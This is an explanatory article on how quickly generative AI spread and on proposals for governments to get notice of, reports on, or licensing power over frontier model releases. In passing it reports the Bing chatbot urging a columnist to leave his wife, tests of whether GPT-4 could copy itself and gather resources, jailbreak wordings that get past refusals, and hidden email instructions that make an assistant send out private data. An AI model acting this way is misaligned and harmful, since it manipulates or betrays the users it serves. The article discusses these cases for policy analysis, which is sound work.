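# Generative AI's rapid commercial spread and the case for government oversight of foundation model release

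## What are foundation models, and how fast did products built on them spread?

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks and build into many products. Most people encounter these models through generative AI, which produces text, images, code, sound or video on request. OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and rivals launched their own within months. The policy dispute that followed is about release, which means giving chosen partners or the public access to a model. Some policymakers wanted governments to see the most capable models before release, and some wanted governments to have the power to block their release. Others thought this was premature, unworkable or too favorable to the largest companies.

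### One model, many products

Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in 2021. *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI* (Clark, Danks and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the US National AI Advisory Committee, contrasted these models with the specialized ones that companies had used before. A firm that wanted to predict which customers would leave trained a model on records of past departures and could use it only for that task. A large language model, which is a foundation model for text, can summarize a document, translate it and identify its topics without separate training for each task.

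Developers usually train such a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they collect terabytes of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for each possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | tokens so far). Developers can use such broad data because the text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label it by hand.

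After pre-training, a model continues text well but answers questions unreliably. The second stage, fine-tuning, trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In *Safeguarding AI*, a report from New York University's Stern business school, Barrett and Hendrix (2023) describe a common form of fine-tuning in which human reviewers rate the model's answers for accuracy, toxicity and other qualities, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answer that scores well.

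Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, it is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, because each parameter takes about two operations per token to make the forecast and four more to work out the corrections. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

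That much arithmetic is expensive. Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023), in *The UK foundation models opportunity*, a briefing from the British government's AI Council, cited estimates of $5 million to $12 million for training GPT-3. Four months later Clark and colleagues wrote that training a large model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Few organizations could pay for a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but had stopped being one within about two years. Lawrence and colleagues attributed big technology firms' dominance of the field to the need for computing power, data and skilled staff.

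Using a finished model costs far less than training one, and the business depends on that difference. The developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access through an interface. Another company's software sends text to the model and gets text back, and that company pays by the token. It writes standing instructions ("you are a patient algebra tutor", say), may attach its own documents, and puts its own name on the product. At its October 2025 developer conference, OpenAI (2025) reported that four million developers had built with its models and that its interface handled six billion tokens a minute. A flaw in the model carries over to every product built on it. The makers of those products can filter the output or change the instructions, but they cannot inspect or repair the model itself.

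Some developers publish the parameters instead. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot undo the release. Meta released Llama 2 this way in July 2023, a few months after the parameters of its first LLaMA model had leaked. According to Barrett and Hendrix, the commercial bet is that a free model that spreads widely might eventually lead to sales of products built on it.

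### The launches of 2022 and 2023

ChatGPT was free and needed no technical skill. Its capabilities were not a leap, since developers had been able to buy access to close relatives of its model, GPT-3.5, for months. OpenAI had mostly added conversational fine-tuning and a chat window, which were enough to attract users quickly. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026), a report for the South Korean outlet iNews24, gives one million sign-ups in the first five days.

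Barrett and Hendrix report that ChatGPT reached 100 million regular users within two months, the fastest start of any app up to then. This is probably the most repeated number in the debate, but it is less reliable than it looks. It comes from the bank UBS, which used web-traffic data to estimate how many people visited the site at least once in January 2023. By 문's account, ChatGPT took about a year to pass 100 million weekly users, a stricter measure. That is still extraordinarily fast, but it is about six times as long.

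Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI since 2019, moved first among the large companies. On February 7, 2023, it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using an early version of OpenAI's next model. Microsoft wanted a larger share of search advertising. Barrett and Hendrix cite its estimate that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in advertising.

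Problems appeared within days. People who checked the launch demonstration found that the chatbot had misstated a clothing retailer's financial results. A user who asked for film times got replies that repeatedly gave the year as 2022. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and advised him to leave his wife. Microsoft admitted that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with a search engine for entertainment, and on February 17 it capped conversations at five turns. The company had tested the product before launch but still learned about this behavior from the public.

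Google had its own strong language models but had not released them to the general public. It announced a chatbot, Bard, on February 6, one day before Microsoft's event. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21.

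In between, on March 14, OpenAI released GPT-4, and this time the model itself was much better. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. The researcher Eric Martínez later argued that the comparison group included too many people retaking the exam after failing it, and estimated that GPT-4 scored closer to the 62nd percentile of first-time takers. That would be a smaller improvement than OpenAI reported, but still a large one for a single model generation. OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data. Anthropic, a startup founded by former OpenAI staff, released its chatbot Claude the same day. Two days later, Microsoft announced Copilot, an assistant for Word, Excel and PowerPoint that ran on OpenAI's technology.

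### Who owned the models, and who paid

In 2023, only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic owned frontier models, with Meta close behind. Other companies built products on top of these models. By mid-March 2023, Snap's chatbot, Duolingo's conversation practice and Khan Academy's tutor all ran on OpenAI's models. So did the Bing chatbot, even though its owner, Microsoft, was one of the largest software companies in the world.

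Microsoft, however, had invested heavily in OpenAI. In January 2023 it announced a new investment that newspapers put at $10 billion, and The Information puts its total at more than $11 billion. Google put $300 million into Anthropic, Barrett and Hendrix report, while selling a competing chatbot. Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion in September 2023, and Google promised up to $2 billion more in October. The startup Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June from a group that included Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. The startups and the companies that supplied their computing depended on each other, and much of the money returned to the investors as payment for cloud services and chips.

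Those sums are small by 2026 standards. Venture investors worldwide put a record $510 billion into startups in the first half of the year (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). OpenAI closed a $122 billion round at the end of March at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic closed a $65 billion round in May at $965 billion, according to Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026). Anthropic's round was more than 200 times the size of Google's $300 million stake.

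Huxiu also gives the two companies 43% of all venture money in that half-year. The two rounds alone come to about 37% of Riley's total, so the higher share presumably includes other money they raised. Huxiu's figure deserves some caution because the same article calls an $8.6 billion share sale by SpaceX the largest in history, although Saudi Aramco raised three times that in 2019. Venture funding is still clearly concentrated. KPMG put venture investment in the third quarter of 2026 at $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), and a handful of AI rounds took billions each. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gives the sector a smaller share than the 82.7% for the first nine months of the year in Dominguez's *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal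 Count Fell 23%* (2026), but Dominguez's figure covers only the United States, where the giant rounds took place.

### Faster than the PC and the internet?

To tell whether this spread was unusual, researchers need to ask similar people the same question about each technology, which company announcements can't replace. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) came close to this in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online in August and November 2024. They gave respondents a short definition of generative AI, then asked whether they used it for their job and, separately, whether they used it outside their job. The wording followed a US census survey that asked about computers in 1984.

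The three economists measured each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981 for personal computers, the opening to commercial traffic in April 1995 for the internet, and the launch of ChatGPT for generative AI. After two years, 39.6% of respondents used generative AI, compared with about 20% for the internet after two years and about 20% for the PC after three. The economists later raised their late-2024 estimate for generative AI to 45% in the 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*.

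The economists disclose that they chose the starting dates partly by asking ChatGPT, but generative AI still ranks ahead of the PC under two alternative dates. Counting the PC from 1977, when three popular home computers went on sale, would make its spread look even slower. Counting generative AI from 2020, when GPT-3 went on sale to developers, would reduce its lead over the internet.

Generative AI's lead over the computer came mostly from use outside work. At work, 27% of employed respondents used generative AI after two years, against 25% who used a computer after three. Outside work the figures were 34% and 5%. A home computer in 1984 was a major purchase, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices and internet connections people already had. Bick and colleagues name low cost as one likely cause of the difference and warn that similar adoption rates at work need not mean similar benefits.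 They also estimated that generative AI assisted only 1% to 5% of all US work hours.

The same survey has continued every quarter. In Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the share of working-age adults who use generative AI for any purpose rises from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. That is about three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet took seven years to reach 60%. Habit has grown more slowly than trial, though. Nearly 90% of users report using the tools every week but only about a quarter use them every day, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

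Other survey estimates of American AI adoption range from 18% to 78%, mostly because the surveys measure different things. The lowest, from the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), is the share of firms that have adopted AI, with a company of ten employees counting as much as one of 100,000. The highest, which TechInformed takes from the same note, is the share of the labor force whose employer has adopted AI, whether or not the workers themselves use it. Both figures can be true if large employers adopted AI first.

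Polls of individuals also differ. Gallup's figure, reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), covers AI of any kind, and a single use in a year is enough to count, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Pew Research Center (2026), polling in the same month, asked only about chatbots and got a lower figure. Edison Research at SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) is the outlier, with weekly use rising 13 percentage points in three months.

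| Source | Who | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | US adults 18–64 | Any use, at work or outside it | 61.8%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Edison Research at SSRS | About 1,000 US adults | Any AI platform in the past week | 52% in February 2026, 65% in May |
| Gallup, in Tech Newsday | 23,717 US employees | Any AI use at work | 21% in mid-2023, 50% in February 2026 (13% daily) |
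| Pew Research Center | Employed adults, in a survey of 5,119 US adults | Chatbots for tasks at work | 38%, February 2026 |
| Allen | US firms | Adoption by the firm | About 18%, end of 2025 |

Edison's May figure is hard to reconcile with the top row. It is higher even though it measures weekly use, a stricter test, in a population that includes retired people. Differences in wording may explain some of the gap, since people shown a list of brand names can recall tools they would not think of as generative AI. The quarterly series, which rose by about four points over a similar period, is the safer guide to the trend.

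The only worldwide figures come from companies. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the end of March 2025, 700 million in August and 800 million in October, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that the total passed 900 million in February 2026 and was about 1.2 billion at the start of December, with more than 100 million paying subscribers. OpenAI counts anyone who sends at least one message in a week as a weekly user, according to its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Growth slowed for a while. In late July 2026, The Information reported that ChatGPT was only then nearing one billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI's target date.

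### Three kinds of speed

People who say that AI is moving too fast for governments may mean that the number of users is growing quickly, that models are becoming more capable, or that companies are releasing new models at shorter intervals. Any of these can happen without the others. The clearest example is ChatGPT's launch, which attracted millions of users even though its model was barely newer than those developers could already pay to use.

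ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in late 2023 to 1.2 billion in December 2026.

Capability is harder to measure because it has no natural unit. The number of parameters is a poor substitute. Clark and colleagues wrote that the largest models grew 1,600-fold between 2019 and 2022, but they started from BERT, with 340 million parameters, when OpenAI's GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion in 2019. Starting from GPT-2 gives about 360-fold. Neither figure measures what the larger models could do. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried a more direct measure in 2025. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then worked out the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. Between 2019 and early 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. The measure is a weak guide to work outside software, and a 50% success rate is too low for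 most jobs, but the measure tracks something models can do.

OpenAI took 33 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it also released a string of other models, several of them clearly better than GPT-4, so improvements reached the public in many small steps rather than a few large ones. GPT-5.1 followed GPT-5 by about three months, in November 2025, but that gap is shorter mostly because a ".1" release is a smaller step than a whole-number one.

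Release dates can also mislead about when a capability first existed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT, but didn't release the model until 15 weeks after that launch. The short gap between the two releases made progress seem to accelerate suddenly in the spring of 2023.

Each kind of speed creates a different problem for governments. With more users, a flaw reaches more people before anyone corrects it, and in a more capable model the flaw can be worse. Shorter intervals between releases leave examiners less time with one model before the next arrives. A six-month review would have fit easily between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but not between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

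## What could governments see of a model before its release?

In early 2023, no Western government had a routine way to learn what developers were finding out about their models in the months before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its public release, and began recruiting outside experts to test it that same month, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. More than 50 specialists in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk helped test early versions, which could give detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities before OpenAI added safeguards. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and the conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so.

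Belfield (2025) wrote in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that until about a year earlier, states had no warning that a company was training a powerful new model and first heard of it from the company's blog post. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) wrote in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that policymakers knew only what the companies had chosen to disclose.

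OpenAI had some idea of GPT-4's performance before training ended. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained smaller models in the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to the results, L(C) = aCᵇ + c. Here C is training compute, L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and c is the error that no amount of compute would remove. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI extended the curve to forecast the model's error, and the forecast was accurate. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, and it was nearly right except on the easiest group, where the model did worse than expected. But a low average error does not show whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

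Companies were also publishing less about their models. OpenAI had published enough about GPT-3 for anyone to estimate its training compute. For GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware, compute, training method and how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason and that safety would matter more as models became more capable. In May 2024, GPT-4 still scored zero for disclosing the size of its training data in Stanford CRFM's transparency index (*OpenAI*, 2024).

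Both are much stronger reasons for keeping the details from rivals and the public than from a government that promises confidentiality. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that he wanted government to have "much more insight" into companies like his.

### From notice to refusal

Proposals for closing the gap differ mainly in how much information and power they would give the government. The weakest is notice, where a developer tells the government that a model exists or that training is about to start. The next is reports on the compute used and the results of the developer's own tests. Hands-on access goes further and lets officials test the model themselves. A stronger proposal would let the government delay a release, for instance until its testers have finished. The strongest would let it refuse a release, so that developers would need a license to release a model.

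A government can learn about a model before its release through notice, reports and access. With all three, it can prepare for the model and argue with the developer. The developer still decides when or whether to release the model, unless the government also has the power to delay or refuse the release.

The ladder is a simplification. Governments can take its steps out of order, and some have had access to a model without a full report on it. Any of the lower steps can also be voluntary or compulsory, which often matters more than the step itself, because a compulsory notice covers companies that would never volunteer a report.

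### The 2021 case for monitoring

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the best-known early argument for government monitoring. They proposed that governments build teams to measure AI continuously, mostly from public information, which would require almost nothing from developers. The teams would count research papers, track scores on standard tests and examine products already on sale. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had shown how this could work by testing more than a hundred face recognition systems and finding that many were less accurate for some demographic groups than for others.

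In a footnote, the authors ruled out giving governments privileged access to company information. Governments would generally look at what an ordinary customer could get, although companies and governments could share some information about security threats confidentially. For language models, the authors recommended watching who was using large amounts of compute, since more compute meant more potential for both benefit and harm. Officials could estimate how much compute developers used by reading their papers.

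Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did not do this, companies would release systems that harmed third parties while governments lacked the tools to respond. Industry would fund measurement schemes that suited its own interests. Releases would surprise policymakers, leading to hurried and badly informed lawmaking.

By June 2023, Whittlestone thought governments had been taken by surprise. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone described policymaking after ChatGPT's launch as "hasty and panicked", citing the reactions of privacy regulators and education officials. But ChatGPT is an awkward example to use in arguing that governments should get information before release, because the surprise was its number of users, which a confidential report on the model's test results would not have predicted. GPT-4 supports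 the argument better, because OpenAI knew how capable it was months before releasing it.

GPT-4 also undermined the 2021 plan, because officials could no longer work out a model's compute from its developer's paper if the developer left the numbers out. Whittlestone's second proposal therefore called for information from inside the companies, which the first had ruled out.

### What a training run report would contain

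Mulani and Whittlestone based their plan on three rounds of interviews, with AI policy researchers, British officials and staff at leading AI companies. They proposed a voluntary pilot run by the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the British government's AI policy unit. It would cover only new foundation models above a threshold of training compute or general capability. They did not specify the threshold, leaving officials to settle the hardest part of the definition.

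For each model, the developer would file a "training run report" in two parts, one of which would cover capabilities. In that part, the developer would describe the model's intended uses, give its scores on the relevant benchmarks, and report the results of every evaluation it had run, including tests for dangerous skills such as cyberattacks, weapon design and self-replication. The developer would also state how large the testing effort was, who took part and what safeguards were in place during the tests.

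The other part would cover compute: the number of operations, the hours of chip time, the number and type of chips, how they were networked, where they were and who supplied them. Some of these figures overlap, which would let officials check one against another. Suppose a developer reports 7.2 million hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s, equivalent to 10,000 chips running for 30 days. An A100 can do about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and training runs typically achieve about 40% of that maximum. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times the figure for GPT-3. If the developer had reported only a tenth of that number, officials would know to ask about the discrepancy.

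Belfield later extended this kind of check to capabilities. Researchers can estimate a model's general performance from its compute and data, so a developer that reports a huge training run but expects only a modest model would need to explain the mismatch.

The developer would file increasingly complete versions of the report before and during training, and before and after release. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the first version at least a month before training began and the pre-release version at least a month before release. The first version could not contain test results, because the model would not exist yet, but it could contain a forecast like the one OpenAI made for GPT-4.

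A policy manager and two technical experts would read the reports, and the experts could be on loan from other organizations. They would use what they learned to advise the rest of government. Standards bodies could use this advice to define which models a law should cover, regulators to write guidance, and national security advisers to plan for misuse and accidents. The team would have no power to stop a release, so a developer that had filed its report could release the model on schedule.

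Three British-based or American developers had promised the government early access to their models that same week. Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons for officials to receive reports as well. Developers run some tests that the government lacks the staff or expertise to run. Officials cannot learn certain facts by using a model, such as how much compute went into it. And a report can arrive before training has finished, when there is no complete model to use.

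The first reason weakens as governments hire better testers, but the other two do not. But reports show officials only the tests the developer chose to run, and officials must trust the developer's account of them. With hands-on access, they can check it themselves. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted governments to have both reports and, shortly before release, access to the model.

The deadline for the pre-release report would depend heavily on the definition of release. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, so the report would have been due by February 14. But Microsoft had already put an early version into Bing on February 7. If that counted as the release, the report would have been due by January 7, or earlier still if giving the model to Microsoft counted. Even with the earliest deadline, officials would probably have had much less time with the results than OpenAI had.

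### From a pilot to a register

Within weeks, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) went further in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*. They recommended a similar voluntary pilot to the US government, as a first step toward compulsory reports on training runs above a compute threshold. They thought that release, and perhaps development, might eventually need a license, but were unsure whether the next generation of models would justify one.

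In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) also proposed voluntary or contractual reporting that would later become compulsory. Developers would notify the government when they began a large training run. The institute, an independent research body, objected to covering only frontier models, because the term is hard to define and its meaning shifts. It wanted reports on every powerful foundation model available in Britain, including information about training data and suppliers. This information would help regulators deal with ordinary harms such as discrimination, but Mulani and Whittlestone's team of three could not have read it all.

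Hadfield and colleagues proposed a national register of AI models. Developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 would have to give a government office confidential descriptions of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but not the model itself. It would be illegal for developers or customers to use an unregistered model. Business customers would therefore have a reason to ask for proof of registration, so the government would not have to find every violator itself.

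Two features bring the register closer to licensing. The office could remove a model from the register, making it unlawful for anyone to use, but only for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. Hadfield and colleagues also described registration as a foundation for licensing in areas where policymakers see a need for it.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea out in detail, with Hadfield among the authors. In their example, a developer would have to register a model that met any of these conditions:

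- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It trained on at least 10¹⁴ tokens.
- It uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time when running. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token.)
- It took at least 10²³ operations to train, and either its data came mainly from a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or tests had shown that it made such work easier.

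As a rule of thumb, compute is six times parameters times tokens, so a model that just reached both the second and third thresholds would need 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Most models would therefore reach the compute threshold first, and the other two would cover models with unusually many parameters or unusually large amounts of data. The last threshold is only about a third of GPT-3's compute, so it could apply to much smaller developers.

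To limit paperwork, McKernon and colleagues would let developers register related models as a family. A new version would need a full filing if it exceeded the family's previous maximum size, compute or data by about 20%, or if it did much better on a test of a dangerous capability. Otherwise, the developer would report little more than its name. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report little more than a name for ChatGPT, the most consequential AI launch of 2022, because its model was so similar to those already on sale.

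The developer would file before public release, not before training. McKernon and colleagues reasoned that early filings are less reliable and that many experimental models never reach the public. They acknowledged that a model could cause harm before release, such as if someone stole its parameters, and that other industries register earlier. American drug companies must file before clinical trials, and pesticide makers before manufacturing. Filing only before public release means governments would not see a model's earlier internal use. Delaney notes in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before the public gets them.

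McKernon and colleagues left licensing out of their proposal because safety standards were still immature, and they insisted that the register was not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But they also list licensing, compulsory audits and mandatory off switches among the measures a register could make possible. People who oppose those measures therefore have some reason to oppose the register too, however light its requirements are.

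| Proposal | When developers would first file | Highest step sought | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark | Never, in general | None, since officials use public information | No |
| Mulani and Whittlestone | A month before training | Access | No |
| Schuett and colleagues | Before training | Access, with licensing possible later | After a voluntary pilot |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | When a large training run begins | Reports, alongside the access already promised | After a voluntary start |
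| Hadfield and colleagues | Before anyone uses the model | Reports, with removal for bad disclosure | Yes |
| McKernon and colleagues | Before public release | Reports, with fines and a ban on unregistered models | Yes |
| Belfield | Before training | Reports | No, under companies' existing pledges |

### Leaks, and tests that nobody runs

Mulani and Whittlestone raised two worries about their own plan. The first was that a report could leak. A competitor might learn how a developer had trained its model, and a criminal might learn which dangerous tasks the model did well. They proposed that only a few trusted officials see unredacted reports, and that the government and the companies agree in advance on who could receive each piece of information. They suggested a system like the Traffic Light Protocol, which cybersecurity agencies use to label information by how widely recipients may share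 it.

Labels prevent careless sharing but not theft by a foreign intelligence service. Mulani and Whittlestone thought a small unit with strong security was unlikely to leak, which is plausible, but they offered no evidence. A successful register would also be a more attractive target than any single company's files, because it would hold every company's secrets. A thief still could not run the model, because none of these proposals puts its parameters in the report.

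To reduce the risk, Belfield suggested that a company could state publicly that its security met its commitments and tell only the government which security level it had reached. He also thought some secrets were not worth much effort to keep. For example, a data center that draws a gigawatt of power is visible in satellite images, and its size makes its likely purpose obvious.

The other worry, which is harder to deal with, is that a developer required to report whatever its tests find can avoid reporting bad news by not running the tests. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested assuring companies that officials would use the results only for agreed purposes, and perhaps protecting companies from lawsuits based on those results. They kept the scheme voluntary partly because they feared that compulsory reporting would reduce the amount and quality of what companies shared. *Responsible Reporting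 for Frontier AI Development*, as summarized by the think tank IAPS, adds the option of removing the developer's name from damaging information.

Anonymity would hide little, since there are only three or four frontier developers and readers could often guess the company from the details. Legal protection would help more, but companies fear not only lawsuits but also that a bad result could lead the government to delay the model. The more power a government has over release, the more a developer has to lose by being candid, so a government that gains the power to refuse a release may get less informative reports.

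The register that McKernon and colleagues designed would make developers share the results of tests they had already run but would not require any particular test, because the available tests were too immature. A company that ran no tests could therefore comply fully. Developers' voluntary promises have the same gap. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level. Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform governments if a model reached a critical capability and posed a serious risk that the company had not reduced. In both cases, notification depends on the company's own assessment of its model.

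Belfield proposes that a company state, before training starts, which internal teams and outside bodies will test the model and how many weeks they will have. Officials could later compare this plan with what happened, and a company that cut its testing short after a worrying early result would have to explain why. This works because the company commits to the plan before it knows the results. It would not stop a company from planning very little testing, although officials would at least know that in advance.

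Companies still lacked clear legal assurances three years after Mulani and Whittlestone suggested them in 2023. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body founded by the leading developers, wrote that uncertainty about what companies may lawfully share was still hampering information sharing, and called for clearer protections. The Forum's view is not neutral, because its members would benefit from those protections, but the outside researchers had proposed the same remedy.

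## Why might rules applied after release come too late?

Most products reach customers without a government's permission. If a toaster catches fire, its maker recalls it and pays damages, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make toaster makers careful. Nearly all software has worked this way too. People who want governments to be able to delay or refuse a model's release have to explain why foundation models need something stricter. Their argument runs roughly like this:

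1. Some models will be able to cause serious harm, through accident or misuse.
2. Once such a model is out, repairs, fines and lawsuits will not prevent or make good enough of that harm.
3. Developers competing with one another will not take enough care on their own.
4. A check before release can find the danger, or can require a safeguard that limits it.
5. The check will prevent more harm than it causes through delay.

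Therefore, governments should set conditions that developers must meet before release.

The argument needs all five premises. The claim that some models will cause serious harm was a forecast that nobody could verify in 2023. Whether the other four hold depends heavily on which kind of harm people have in mind.

### Common flaws and rare disasters

An ordinary flaw in a popular model can harm many people before anyone fixes it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million each week. With 100 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in late 2023, that is 100 people a week, and with 1.2 billion it is 1,200. The total grows each week the flaw goes unfixed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from relevant sectors for AI safety* (2023) adds that many products built on these models already had millions of users, so a flaw could reach a huge number of people on its first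 day. The institute's later paper on drug regulation, *Safe before sale* (2023), warns that a model shared by many products can become a single point of failure.

But a developer that runs a model on its own servers, unlike a carmaker, can fix it for everyone at once. Microsoft, for example, limited the length of Bing's conversations ten days after launch. The scale argument is therefore strongest for flaws that go unnoticed, such as a slight bias in how a model ranks job applicants, and for open-weight models, whose developers cannot recall the copies. *What Does the FDA Do*, by the policy research group AI Now Institute, argues more generally that enforcement often comes too long after the harm to remedy it.

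The argument from severity concerns a few models that might enable a disaster even with a single user, if they can help that person make a pandemic virus. A fine could not undo the harm, and no company could pay for the damage. Economists call a company judgment-proof when the harm it might cause exceeds everything it owns. Beyond that point, a larger penalty no longer makes it more careful. Compulsory insurance would not solve this, since private insurers cannot cover losses on that scale either.

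The arguments from scale and severity support different rules. If the concern is scale, the rule should cover any model with a large audience, even one with modest abilities. It should require tests for common faults, gradual release and quick repairs, and regulators would hardly need the power to block a release. If the concern is severity, the rule should cover only models that might have dangerous capabilities, and it should apply before anyone outside the company uses them. Regulators would then need the power to block a release, because testing would achieve little if a company could still release a model found to help make a virus. A threshold based on user numbers would miss a virus-designing model with 500 customers, and one based on training compute would miss a small chatbot that gives bad medical advice to 50 million people.

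### "Frontier AI Regulation"

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the fullest version of the severity argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers, and they did not all endorse every claim. They used "frontier AI" unusually narrowly, to mean highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They did not think any model then in use was that dangerous, but since nobody could predict when one would be, they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be.

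Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle. One is that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A model's average error falls smoothly as training compute grows, yet particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have improved quite suddenly. They acknowledge critics' view that the suddenness comes from how the skills are scored. Suppose a model gets credit only if it produces ten correct tokens in a row. If its accuracy on each token rises from 80% to 95%, its score jumps from 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, to 0.95¹⁰, about 60%. A finer measure would have shown steady progress and might have let researchers predict the jump. The jump can still be what matters for safety, because a recipe for a toxin with one wrong step may be useless.

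Users also find abilities that developers missed. Simply asking existing models to reason step by step turned out to make them better at hard problems. Years after GPT-3's launch, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. If it takes a million users to find a capability, a team of government testers checking the model before release will probably miss it too. The best response is to release models in stages, with a power to stop between them.

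Another reason is that developers struggle to keep a released model from causing harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send them the user's private data. The model often cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones, because the same persuasive paragraph can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

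The last reason is that capabilities spread. Since running a model costs far less than training one, many more people could misuse a model than could build one. They might get it because the developer published it, someone stole it, or another developer reproduced it. DeepMind had a model better than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Outside researchers took two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. These cases also show that a government that blocks one developer from releasing a model gains only months or a couple of years, unless it can block the imitators as well.

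Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would write safety standards, which could later become law. Disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers would let regulators see how models are developed. To secure compliance, governments could start with voluntary certification, give an authority the power to fine companies, or require a license.

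The paper also drafted some initial standards. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably they do what users and developers intend. Outside experts would test them too. A capability would count as dangerous only if it made harm significantly more likely than existing tools did. After release, developers would repeat a lighter assessment, perhaps every three months. What they found would determine how they could release the model:

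| What the tests find | What the developer may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Release without extra limits | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions |
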